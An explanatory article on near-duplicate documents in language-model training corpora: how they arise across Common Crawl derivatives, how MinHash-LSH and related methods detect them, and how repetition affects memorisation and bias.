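# Near-duplicate documents across text collections: how they arise, and their effect on memorisation and bias in language-model pre-training

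## What is a near-duplicate document, and what do extra copies do in training?

A large language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It learns to do this mainly in pre-training, a long first phase in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text, the corpus, more probable. Developers usually build a corpus by merging collections that different groups made for their own purposes. For example, the corpus of *K2-V2* (2025), a language model with openly documented training data, combines 99 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of periodic web crawls, with separate collections of case law, patents, European Parliament debates, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and chat logs.

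The same document can arrive by several of these routes. A court ruling may come once from a case-law collection and twice more from web pages, each time with a different header, different page numbers and perhaps a download date. A reader would recognise all three as the same ruling, but a character-by-character comparison would not match them. Near-duplicates are documents like these, which overlap almost completely without being identical. Unless someone removes the extra copies, each one is used in training as a separate text.

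### How a copy gains weight

Pre-training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a single document x, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, use the mean next-token cross-entropy, which comes to

ℓ(x) = −(1/|x|) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where |x| is the number of tokens. Text that the model predicts with certainty has a loss of zero, and text that it finds improbable has a high one. The loss of the whole corpus is the average over its documents. If document xᵢ occurs nᵢ times, its term occurs nᵢ times in the sum, and collecting equal terms gives

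L = (1/Σnᵢ) Σ nᵢ·ℓ(xᵢ)

So a text with n copies has n times the weight of a text with one.

A toy corpus of 99 documents contains 50 copies of one bankruptcy notice and single copies of 49 other documents. The notice has 50/99 of the weight in the corpus loss, slightly more than the other documents combined. If a change to the parameters lowers the loss on the notice by 0.1 and raises the loss on each of the other 49 documents by 0.1, the corpus loss changes by (−50 × 0.1 + 49 × 0.1)/99, or about −0.001. This counts as an improvement, although the model has become worse at 49 of the 50 distinct texts. With only one copy of the notice, the same change would raise the corpus loss by (−0.1 + 4.9)/50 = 0.096, and training would move the parameters the other way.

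Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, separates the contribution of extra copies to the average loss. If d is the share of documents that are extra copies, the average loss is L = (1 − d)·L̄ + d·β, where L̄ is the average over distinct texts, each counted once, and β is the average over the extra copies alone, which Allamanis calls the duplication bias. In the toy corpus, d is 49/99 and β is the loss on the notice. Deduplication sets d to zero.

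The formula needs two qualifications. First, training runs usually average over tokens rather than documents, in which case a text's weight is its number of copies times its length, and a long ruling outweighs a short notice even when each appears only once. Second, the formula describes the training objective, which is not quite the same as what the finished model is like. Once the model predicts the notice almost perfectly, ℓ(notice) is near zero and further copies change the model little. Fifty copies therefore need not have fifty times the effect of one, and their actual effect has to be measured by experiment.

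Near-duplicates differ slightly, but the loss is a sum over tokens, so the same reasoning applies to each passage. If fifty versions of a document share a passage, its wording counts about fifty times, while a header found in only one version counts once.

### Five kinds of repetition

People use "duplicate" for at least five different things, and the right treatment differs from one to the next.

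Exact copies match character for character. They are easy to find, because a short fingerprint computed from each file will coincide.

Comparing fingerprints does not detect near-duplicates. The textbook section *Near-duplicates and shingling* gives the example of web pages that differ only in the date and time of their last modification. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) shows a pair of news sentences that differ by one comma. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues), which used a crawl from April 1996, mentions an early case, a US Federal Trade Commission ruling on consumer credit that had spread over the web in many slightly reformatted copies, some of them partial.

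Sometimes the documents differ and only a passage recurs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, give page templates, navigation bars, copyright notices, quoted passages and snippets of code as examples. Similarly, a court may paste the same paragraph on the standard of review into hundreds of otherwise unrelated decisions. Such passages are hard to handle with methods that work on whole documents. Wang and colleagues point out that a looser similarity threshold would catch more of them but would also discard documents with plenty of unique text.

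Semantic duplicates have the same meaning but different wording. A parliamentary speech and its official translation, for example, share almost no character sequences but have the same content. Kazdan and colleagues model each document as arising from a meaning and a surface form, with semantic duplicates sharing the meaning but differing in surface form. They also propose that two documents are effective duplicates if they push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction during training, so a pair may count as duplicates for one model but not for another.

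Templated documents, in which names, dates and sums are filled into standard wording, are the hardest case and the most important one for official notices. They look alike but report different events. Lee and colleagues found web pages advertising a flight from Halifax to Basel and one from Maui to Dubrovnik in otherwise almost identical sentences. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for classifying scanned documents by type, calls such a pair a "template match". Its examples are one purchase order form completed for two orders and one circular letter sent to two recipients. The audit counts these pairs as duplicates, although it acknowledges that they are different documents in the ordinary sense, because the benchmark tests only classification by type, which the filled-in values don't affect. That reasoning doesn't hold for language-model training, where the filled-in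 values matter because they contain the information a notice is meant to convey, such as which company went bankrupt and by what date its creditors must file.

These kinds overlap. Lee and colleagues treat templated pages as near-duplicates and remove them. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a web corpus that was checked for literal and semantic repetition in separate passes. It classifies a page as semantically redundant if Common Crawl visited it twice and it had changed just enough between visits for the literal comparison to miss it, though most people would call that a near-duplicate.

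### Measuring overlap

The usual numerical measure of how similar two documents are goes back to Broder and colleagues. They cut each document into shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words, and keep the set of distinct ones. Their example, "a rose is a rose is a rose", has five runs of four words, but two of the runs occur twice, so the set has three members: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is". Because neighbouring shingles overlap, the set retains much of the word order.

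The Jaccard similarity of two documents with shingle sets A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If two versions of a ruling have 1,000 shingles each and share 900, each has 100 of its own. Together they have 1,100 distinct shingles, so J = 900/1,100 ≈ 0.82. This is lower than the 90% of shingles each version shares with the other because the denominator includes the unshared shingles from both.

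A common threshold is 0.8, so these two rulings just qualify as near-duplicates. Two recent corpora that use it are *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026). But the figure is a convention, and the textbook suggests 0.9, at which the pair would count as two separate documents. *The Pile* (2021), a widely used English corpus, used roughly 0.5 for its web text. For documents of equal size, a threshold of 0.5 requires about 67% of shingles in common, 0.8 about 89%, and 0.9 about 95%. In *SoftDedup*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object to any such threshold, arguing that duplication is a matter of degree and that a high threshold lets close copies through while a low one discards useful text.

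Shingle length also affects the score. Changing one word in the middle of a document changes every shingle that contains it, which means five shingles if shingles are five words long. Suppose two bankruptcy notices of 204 words concern different companies and are identical except for four filled-in words that stand well apart. If no shingle recurs within a notice, each has 200 five-word shingles, of which 20 contain a changed word. The notices share the other 180, so J = 180/220 ≈ 0.82, the same score as the two versions of one ruling. With the three-word shingles of *SomaliWeb v1*, the notices score higher, at 190/214 ≈ 0.89. Because Jaccard similarity measures shared wording, no threshold can separate second copies of a report on one event from first reports of another.

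Jaccard similarity can also be low when a long document contains all of a short one. If a notice with 200 shingles appears in full inside a gazette issue with 2,000, the similarity is only 0.1. Broder and colleagues therefore define containment, the share of A's shingles that also occur in B, which is 1 for the notice in the gazette. They also observe that resemblance is not transitive. Consecutive drafts of a paper may be roughly the same while the first and the hundredth are not, so a duplicate cluster, a group of documents linked by a chain of matches, can contain documents that hardly resemble each other. Comparing every pair in a corpus of billions of documents is impractical, so corpus builders estimate the similarity from short signatures.

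### Memorisation and bias

Extra copies raise two concerns that are easily confused. The first is verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a training passage word for word when given the text before it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by splitting a training sequence into a prefix and a continuation, then giving the model the prefix. The model generates text by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. If the output matches the original continuation, that continuation is extractable. The paper's example is a model that completes "My phone number is" with the number that followed those words in its training data. Its measurements require an exact match over 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

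The test's yes-or-no result can mislead, because a continuation may have a high probability overall and still fail if another token is slightly more probable at one position. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, therefore give each passage a graded score: the log probability that the model assigns to the true continuation, log P(s | p), where p is the prefix and s is the continuation.

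For legal text there is a more serious difficulty. A capable model may well complete "the judgment of the district court is" correctly for a ruling that its developers never had, because so many rulings end that way. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that reproduction is evidence of memorisation only if the passage is more probable than comparable text from outside the training data. Their procedure takes N control passages that match the suspect one in source, format and length but were not in the corpus, scores all of them in the same way, and computes

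p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 controls scores as high as the suspect passage, p̂ is 0.01. The corpus must contain neither exact copies nor near-duplicates of the controls, since Cooper and colleagues reason that a model trained on a slightly different version of a text has still been trained on its content. Rulings written after the training data ends are the obvious source of controls, but their standard paragraphs will often be in the corpus already, so a fair comparison has to use passages particular to the case.

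The other worry is repeated-text bias, a model's tendency to favour text that occurs in many copies or near-copies more than the content would justify. A model trained on fifty copies of one registry's insolvency notice might favour that registry's phrasing or customary deadlines whenever it writes about insolvency, without ever quoting the notice. The term is narrower than the everyday sense of "bias" and does not imply prejudice.

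"Beyond what its content would justify" is the difficult part of that definition, because it assumes some idea of the right weight. Allamanis, writing about models of program code, suggests asking what data the model will be used on. Programmers paste repeated code rather than typing it, so a tool that predicts their next keystrokes should not learn from the copies, but a tool for deciphering obscured programs full of pasted libraries should. The same question separates two situations that look identical in a corpus of notices. If a registry issues ten thousand notices from one template, the template really is that common, and a model is right to expect it. If fifty websites republish a single notice, the count of fifty reflects how often websites republish notices, not how often the events they describe happen.

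### Copies that nobody chose

Developers often repeat a document or a source in training on purpose, which is called upsampling. In the loss formula, giving a document a weight of 5 has the same effect as accidentally leaving four extra copies of it in the data. Using the same kind of weights, He and colleagues express deduplication as a weight of 1 for the copy that stays and 0 for the others. They hold that repetition should be a deliberate choice, not an unintended consequence.

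A document can be repeated in training because someone chose to repeat it or because extra copies went unnoticed, and *The Pile* contains both kinds of repetition. Its builders set the weights of its components by judgement, favoured academic texts and small collections, and allowed no more than three passes over any component. They lacked the computer memory to look for duplicates across the whole corpus, so they looked only within the two web collections where they expected most of them. The limit of three passes therefore applied to components, not to individual documents. A document that appeared in three components, each with a weight of two, would have had a repeat count of six without anyone knowing.

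*K2-V2* takes the opposite approach. It first removes near-duplicates across all its collections, and names control over upsampling as the most important benefit of doing so. It then restores repetition in fixed steps. A web document with more than 1,000 duplicates gets a weight of 10, so a disclaimer with 2,000 copies counts ten times instead of two thousand. The paper describes these weights as heuristic, and ten may well be the wrong figure, but the developers can look it up and change it.

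## Why do the same documents turn up in separately built collections?

Most large text collections come from a few public archives, above all Common Crawl. A team that wants Turkish web text will usually download Common Crawl's snapshots rather than crawl the web itself. It will then pick out the pages in Turkish, discard what looks like junk and publish the rest. Several teams have done this with different filters, so their corpora overlap even where no team copied from another.

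### How copies arise

The same documents can turn up in separately built collections because different teams filter the same crawl, as happened with the multilingual corpora FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) reports 13.3 million Turkish documents, with 9.19 billion tokens, that both corpora contain. The true overlap is larger, because the paper's figures for pairs of Turkish corpora add up to its total for texts found in exactly two corpora, and so exclude any text that a third corpus also contains.

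Copies also arise because **crawlers return to the same pages**. The German Academic Web archive has crawled the sites of about 150 German universities and similar institutions roughly twice a year since 2012. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) extracted 786 million texts from the web pages in 26 of these crawls, and only 111 million of the texts were distinct. Of the distinct texts, 32% appeared in more than one crawl, so the repetition must come largely from long-lived pages and from pages fetched several times in one round. The comparison was exact, so the 111 million will still include near-duplicates. The pattern also holds for the wider web. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, one deduplication pass reduced a pool of Common Crawl pages from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion before the search for near-duplicates began.

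Builders also **assemble new corpora from old ones**. CulturaX, for instance, combines the multilingual corpus mC4 with OSCAR, and both derive from Common Crawl. In Arabic, CulturaX and the source that Alrashed and Orabona label C4 share 9.16 billion tokens found in no other source, more than any other Arabic pair. Much of this text is presumably in CulturaX because its builders took it from mC4, although Alrashed and Orabona describe it as text that two independent teams both thought worth keeping.

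Documents can also pass through several collections. The English corpus C4 went into RedPajama, and SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama. Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda*, merged C4 with SlimPajama and so found many C4 documents twice. They also included a version of *The Pile*. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that 66% of the documents in *The Pile* have an exact copy elsewhere in it, which they attributed to deliberate upsampling. When one team repeats documents on purpose for its own training run, the next team to merge those files inherits the copies as ordinary duplicates.

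A corpus's stated sources are not always a good guide to its contents. Elazar and colleagues report that half of RedPajama's distinct documents come from C4, as expected. The English part of mC4 was supposed to contain all of C4, which would make up about 9% of it, but they found only 0.04%. They count duplicates by hashing the whole text, which would miss pages that the two corpora had cleaned differently, so the real overlap may be higher. They also describe half of OpenWebText's distinct documents as originating from *The Pile*, although OpenWebText is older and shared documents alone don't show which corpus had them first.

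**Syndication and mirrors** put the same text at many web addresses. *AQL-Lite* (2026), which describes a pipeline for Arabic web text, lists mirrors, reposts and scraped news among the main sources of duplication. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) gives an English example: four versions of a short biography of the band Rome, all from DCLM, a corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages. In one version the biography follows a radio station's list of advertisers, and in another it is a dated blog post with a track listing underneath. Two of the four misspell the name of the band's record label in the same place, so they probably descend from a common copy.

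The four biographies are nearly the same, but DCLM's quality classifier gave them scores ranging from 0.042 to 0.196. A stricter cut-off would have kept some and dropped others, so two teams with slightly different filters can end up with different copies of the same text, each surrounded by different page text.

Removing repeated web addresses does not remove all repeated texts, though some builders rely on it. The *101 Billion Arabic Words Dataset* (2024), for instance, was deduplicated by URL. When Idahl and colleagues compared their German web pages with the German part of FineWeb-2, 6.2% matched by URL but 11.3% matched by text. URLs are still useful for quickly estimating overlap. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two generations of seven South Slavic web corpora and finds that the share of common URLs roughly predicts the share of common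 texts.

Finally, a builder may **combine an aggregator with the archives it draws on**. peS2o is a collection of scientific papers from journals and arXiv, the preprint server. *Zyda* includes both peS2o and a separate arXiv collection. The data pool in *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had two sources of arXiv papers and two of Wikipedia. Court rulings, covered in a later section, reach corpora in much the same way.

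### Why the copies differ

Every step between the original document and the corpus can change the text. An extraction program has to estimate which parts of a web page's code are the article and which are menus, captions or comments, and two programs will give different results. Providers add their own headers and footers, and authors correct or extend a page after someone has copied it.

PDFs bring further differences, partly because some builders run optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the letters from an image of the page and sometimes misreads them. Idahl and colleagues found more matches by text than by URL for web pages, but more by URL than by text for German PDFs. About 16.9% of the German PDFs had the same URL as a document in FinePDFs, a corpus extracted from PDFs, and only 15.6% had a matching text. So at least 1.3% shared a URL with a FinePDFs document but did not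 match it as text. Differences in extraction are one likely cause, but the file may also have changed between crawls, or the search may have missed a match. Conversely, 2.4 million PDFs that differed as files contained exactly the same text as another PDF.

Anonymisation changes few words but spreads the changes through the whole document. Suppose a ruling of 2,000 words mentions a party's surname 40 times, well spaced, and one publisher replaces the surname with an initial. If no shingle recurs, the two versions have 1,996 five-word shingles each and share 1,796 of them, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 1,796/2,196 ≈ 0.82. With 13-word shingles, each changed name affects 13 shingles, so the versions share 1,468 of 1,988 and J falls to 1,468/2,508 ≈ 0.59. At a threshold of 0.8, the pair counts as duplicates with five-word shingles but not with 13-word shingles.

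*Zyda* shows this effect on real documents. Tokpanov and colleagues used 13-word shingles and tried two similarity thresholds. The arXiv collection shrank from 24.3 billion tokens to 19.5 billion at a threshold of 0.8, and to 4.7 billion at 0.4. They inspected examples and found that the lower threshold was matching the same paper in two formats, especially between peS2o and arXiv. They had already lowercased the text and removed punctuation and extra spaces, so the versions must have differed in their words, perhaps in how formulas or references were converted. Some of the extra matches will be false, since a low threshold also matches papers that are merely similar. But if most are genuine, the usual threshold of 0.8 missed most of the overlap.

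### Overlap in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi

Alrashed and Orabona made the most detailed measurements across collections. They took seven Arabic, five Turkish and six Hindi corpora, applied the same quality filters to every corpus in a language, and merged them. Then they searched the merged text for near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.8 and kept one document from each cluster.

| Language | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens removed | Documents removed |
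|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 300.9 billion | 177.8 billion | 40.9% | 36.9% |
| Turkish | 307.2 billion | 167.6 billion | 45.4% | 44.4% |
| Hindi | 130.3 billion | 76.2 billion | 41.5% | 40.2% |

The mean token reduction across the three languages shown is 42.6%, but the paper gives an average of 39.8%. In places it mentions four languages, and a fourth with a reduction of about 31% would produce the stated figure, so the average may be left over from an earlier version.

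The Arabic figure includes duplicates within individual sources as well as between them, because the search ran over everything at once. The paper's abstract therefore overstates duplication between sources by attributing the whole figure to it. The paper's figures for each Arabic source help to separate the two kinds of duplication.

| Arabic source | Documents before (millions) | Documents lost (millions) | Survival | Texts shared with another source (millions) |
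|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs | 0.68 | 0.01 | 98.5% | 0.006 |
| ArabicWeb24 | 36.81 | 2.27 | 93.8% | 10.30 |
| CulturaX | 68.08 | 23.84 | 65.0% | 34.41 |
| C4 | 44.91 | 18.05 | 59.8% | 23.86 |
| ClusterLab | 11.63 | 5.10 | 56.1% | 0.32 |
| FineWeb-2 | 57.20 | 25.15 | 56.0% | 32.00 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 64.05 | 30.04 | 53.1% | 23.51 |

ClusterLab (the *101 Billion Arabic Words Dataset*) is the clearest case of repetition within a single source. It lost 5.10 million documents, but only 0.32 million of its texts occur in any other source. Each shared text can account for at most one of those losses, so at least 4.78 million of the lost documents, or 94%, were copies within ClusterLab. Removing duplicates by URL would have left this kind of repetition in place.

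The same reasoning gives a rough split for Arabic as a whole. If a text occurs in k sources, removing the copies between sources takes out k − 1 documents. The last column of the table adds up to 124.4 million and covers 47.9 million distinct texts, so copies between sources account for 124.4 − 47.9 = 76.5 million of the 104.5 million removals. The other 28 million, a little over a quarter, were repeats within a source. Copies between sources therefore make up about 27% of the Arabic documents that went in, compared with 37% for all removals.

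For Turkish, the calculation puts 30% of the removals within sources. For Hindi, it fails because it allows at most 3.1 million repeats within the six sources, but one of them, the verified part of an Indian corpus called Sangraha, must have had at least 5.3 million. The paper's tables evidently do not all count the same clusters, so the Arabic and Turkish splits are also approximate.

Survival rates also depend on the order of processing. Alrashed and Orabona keep whichever document in a cluster their program reaches first. ArabicWeb24 shares 10.30 million texts with other sources but lost only 2.27 million documents, so its copy must have been kept in at least 8 million cases. If the program had reached ArabicWeb24 last, that source would have lost all 10.30 million, and its survival rate would have been at most 72% instead of 93.8%. Alrashed and Orabona credit the high rate to a pipeline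 that captures text other pipelines drop. That may be partly right, since 72% would still be high, but a good part of the figure comes from the processing order.

HPLT 2.0 has the lowest survival rate, but its shared texts amount to 37% of its documents, against 56% for FineWeb-2. At least 6.5 million of the documents it lost were repeats within HPLT 2.0 itself. The survival rates show how much of each source ended up in this merged corpus, but they are a poor measure of how much of a source's content is unique.

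Only 5,551 of the roughly 680,000 Arabic documents in FinePDFs have a match in the other six sources, so nearly all of them would be kept whatever order the sources were deduplicated in. Those six sources consist of web pages, not PDFs.

In all three languages, the search will also have removed some documents that share a template but are about different things, especially because this study's shingles are runs of five characters, not words.

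Even so, most distinct texts appeared in only one source. After deduplication, 27% of the Arabic documents, 31% of the Turkish and 33% of the Hindi had come from more than one source. A later section covers whether those shared texts are better than the rest.

### Overlap in English corpora

The *Zyda-2* analysis covers four English datasets made mostly from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, the earlier *Zyda* and the Common Crawl part of the Dolma corpus. Removing copies between them at a similarity threshold of about 0.85 reduced the total by 11.6%, from 7.43 to 6.57 trillion tokens. Dolma lost 20% of its tokens, DCLM 13% and *Zyda* 11%. FineWeb-Edu lost nothing because Tokpanov and colleagues ranked it first and always kept the copy from the highest-ranked dataset.

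The ranking will have caused some texts to disappear from both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Documents that also appeared in a broad version of FineWeb-Edu were removed from DCLM as duplicates, and that version was afterwards cut down to its higher-scoring documents.

The 11.6% figure in *Zyda-2* covers only copies between datasets, so it doesn't show that English corpora contain less repetition than Arabic ones. Tokpanov and colleagues found that about 80% of the content within DCLM and within FineWeb-Edu was duplicated. FineWeb-Edu's builders had removed copies inside each Common Crawl snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stayed online for years could remain in the dataset once per snapshot. DCLM's builders had split their data into ten parts and deduplicated each one separately, and one advertisement for a website-safety checker still had close to a million copies. *Zyda* and Dolma,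 whose builders had deduplicated each dataset as a whole, contained few internal copies.

Zhao and colleagues report a similar number for the training pool of *MobileLLM-R2*, a small language model from Meta. The pool had over 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources, and deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens. Most of the duplication was between three Common Crawl derivatives: DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Dolma 3. The figure matches the one for *Zyda-2* only by coincidence, since Zhao and colleagues also looked for copies within sources, and their pool also contained code, mathematics and synthetic text. Their method was different too. After removing exact copies, they used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treated two texts as duplicates if their embeddings were similar enough. This can catch paraphrases that comparing shingles misses.

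The two English results are hard to reconcile. If 80% of DCLM's 3.85 trillion tokens were redundant, deleting them would remove about 3.1 trillion, but 11.6% of 15 trillion is only about 1.7 trillion. Zhao and colleagues may have started from a smaller or cleaner version of DCLM, or their method may have missed many copies. The 80% may also include every document that has a copy, even the one that deduplication would keep.

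Collections that draw on other material overlap much less. *Common Corpus* (2025), built largely from sources other than web crawls, shares under 2% of its pages with the 1,000 largest domains of FineWeb, an English corpus from Common Crawl. Idahl and colleagues searched three other German corpora, two of them derived from Common Crawl, for near-duplicates of the German documents in their archive of university pages. They found no candidate for 88% of the documents, although the pages were on the open web. Their archive was built by crawling a short list of sites in depth, while Common Crawl covers the web broadly. The 88% is approximate because the search can miss copies and returns some pairs that fall below the usual threshold.

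## How are near-duplicates found across billions of documents?

A corpus of N documents contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a search for near-duplicates has to skip nearly all of them. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair among 3 million web pages, which took five days on a machine with 32 processor cores. *Olmo 3* had 12.7 billion documents left after removing exact copies, about 4,200 times as many. Comparing every pair of those on the same machine would take about 18 million times as long, or roughly 245,000 years, because the number of pairs grows with the square of N. The standard shortcut, MinHash-LSH, processed the 3 million pages in two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

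### Signatures

MinHash replaces a document's set of shingles with a short list of numbers called a signature. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number in the document. It then repeats this with other hash functions, and the smallest numbers together form the signature. Bore and colleagues use 112 functions, so every signature has 112 numbers, whatever the document's length.

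Signatures are useful because the chance that two of them agree at a given position equals the Jaccard similarity of the documents. Suppose the documents have shingle sets A and B. Under one hash function, every shingle in A ∪ B is equally likely to have the lowest number. The documents have the same minimum exactly when that lowest shingle occurs in both, which happens with probability |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|.

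The share of positions at which two signatures agree therefore estimates the similarity J. With k hash functions, the standard error of this estimate is √(J(1 − J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* uses 64 functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 at J = 0.5. With 112 functions and J = 0.8, it is about 0.04, so estimates of 0.76 or 0.84 are common.

### Bands and the match probability

Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of pairs. The second half of the method, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), divides each signature into B bands of R numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all R numbers match in at least one band. The program finds these matches by sorting the bands or looking them up in a table, without examining pairs that have no band in common.

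For a pair with similarity s, one position agrees with probability s, and a whole band agrees with probability s^R. The band fails to match with probability 1 − s^R, and all B bands fail with probability (1 − s^R)^B. The probability that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

P(s) = 1 − (1 − s^R)^B

With 112 numbers in 14 bands of 8, a pair with similarity s = 0.8 has a 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168 chance of matching in each band. The probability that it matches in none of the 14 bands is 0.832¹⁴ ≈ 0.076, so the method finds the pair about 92% of the time. The table compares these settings with those of two real pipelines.

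| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 (*Olmo 3*) | 16 bands of 4 (*SomaliWeb v1*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 9% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These values follow from the formula, but the 98.4% that *SomaliWeb v1* gives for its own setting at 0.8 does not. Longer bands make accidental matches rarer, and more bands give a true pair more chances to match. The curve is steepest near s = (1/B)^(1/R), which is 0.72 for 14 bands of 8. No setting gives a sharp cut-off. If the intended threshold is 0.8, 14 bands of 8 will miss 8% of the pairs exactly at the threshold and pick up more than half of those at 0.7.

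### From candidate pairs to one surviving copy

A builder can remove the false matches by computing the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. *SomaliWeb v1* does this, which is why it can use such loose bands. It formed 82,679 clusters from 196,575 documents and kept one document from each cluster. Exact checking can't recover a pair that never became a candidate. Some pipelines also skip the check. *Olmo 3* checked candidates among web pages but not among scientific PDFs.

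The next step turns matching pairs into clusters, usually by grouping all documents connected by a chain of matches. Suppose a document exists in eleven successive versions of 1,000 shingles each, and each version replaces 100 of the original shingles with new ones. Neighbouring versions share 900 shingles, which again gives J ≈ 0.82. Versions two steps apart share 800, which gives J ≈ 0.67. The first and eleventh versions share no shingles, but the chain puts them in the same cluster, and a builder who keeps one document per cluster will lose one or both of them. Exact checking does not prevent this, because every link in the chain is a true match at a threshold of 0.8.

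*Olmo 3* rechecked each linked group. In groups of fewer than 500 documents, it computed the similarity of every pair, using shingles of three tokens instead of the five used in the first search. This was too slow for larger groups, so it ran a second MinHash search on them with 200 bands of 31. By the formula, this finds 99.96% of pairs at a similarity of 0.9 but only 18% at 0.8. The effective threshold was therefore stricter in the largest groups, the kind that a heavily republished notice or a common template would produce.

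The builder then has to choose which copy to keep. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled version in each group of near-duplicates. For a court ruling, this could mean keeping a corrected text instead of the original, or an anonymised version instead of one with names.

### What other methods find and miss

The alternative that takes the least computation is to compare fingerprints of whole texts, called content hashes, which finds only exact copies. *Olmo 3* did this before running MinHash. It removed 24% of the documents by comparing hashes within each Common Crawl snapshot, then another 43% of the original number by comparing them across all 104 snapshots. Nearly two-thirds of the exact copies were therefore found only by comparing snapshots with each other.

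Some pipelines use a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To record a phrase, the program applies several hash functions to it and sets the bits at the resulting positions to one. To look a phrase up, it checks whether all of that phrase's bits are one. A recorded phrase always passes this check, but a new phrase occasionally passes too if other phrases have set the same bits.

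*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, describes a method that looks up each document's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in such a filter. It deletes a paragraph if too many of the paragraph's n-grams have occurred before, and the whole document if too many of the document's have. In *FLUX* (2026), Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues use one filter for two Common Crawl snapshots, so that text from one counts as already seen in the other.

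MinHash compares a document with other individual documents, whereas a Bloom filter compares it with all earlier documents taken together. A Bloom filter could therefore flag a new court ruling as a duplicate if it consists largely of standard paragraphs from a hundred earlier rulings, even though it closely resembles none of them.

In *LSHBloom*, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on sets of 50,000 texts of scientific articles. They made duplicates by extracting the same article with different programs or by cutting its text off at a random point. The n-gram filters found the most duplicates, but also flagged many unique documents when duplicates were rare. Exact paragraph matching, as in one method from the Dolma corpus, found fewer than 40% of the duplicates. MinHash-LSH found 70% to 90%, with fewer false alarms than the n-gram filters.

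Khan and colleagues got their best MinHash results with a surprisingly loose setting that used single words as shingles and a threshold of 0.5. This setting suits texts full of extraction errors, but it ignores word order and would almost always count two notices from the same template as copies.

A suffix array finds repeated passages rather than similar documents. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Copies of the same passage are therefore next to each other, and one pass through the list finds all the repeats. This would catch a notice reprinted inside a long gazette issue, which Jaccard similarity misses. *Olmo 3* searched for repeats of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words, and removed 14% of the remaining text.

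This method easily misses near-duplicates with small changes. The two versions of the anonymised ruling in the earlier example differ about every 50 words. No passage of 80 words is identical in both, so a suffix-array search with a 500-byte minimum match would find nothing, even though the two share most of their five-word shingles.

### Evidence from old newspapers

Nobody knows how many near-duplicates a web corpus contains, so it is hard to measure how many a method misses. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, avoided this problem by using old American newspapers. Local papers took much of their content from news agencies, and copies of a story appeared within a few days of each other. Human annotators could therefore read every front-page article from a few chosen days and find all the copies. Two articles counted as duplicates if they came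 from the same agency story, however heavily a paper had shortened it and however many OCR errors it contained.

The duplicates shared little exact wording. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.30 with three-word shingles and 0.23 with five-word shingles. Nearly a fifth of the pairs shared no run of ten words. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, a pair with a similarity of 0.23 has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of becoming a candidate.

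Silcock and colleagues tuned each method on one day's newspapers and tested it on others. They scored the results with the Adjusted Rand Index, which is 100 if the clusters match the annotators' exactly and about 0 if they agree no better than chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MinHash-LSH | 73.7 |
| Exact overlap of every pair | 75.0 |
| Embeddings | 91.5 |
| Embeddings, then a second network that reads close pairs together | 93.7 |

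Computing the exact overlap of every pair was barely better than MinHash-LSH. So the main weakness was Jaccard similarity itself rather than LSH's approximation, because Jaccard similarity is a poor guide to common origin when the text is this noisy. Datasets that include scanned court reports or old gazettes will probably have the same problem, and a larger MinHash signature won't fix it.

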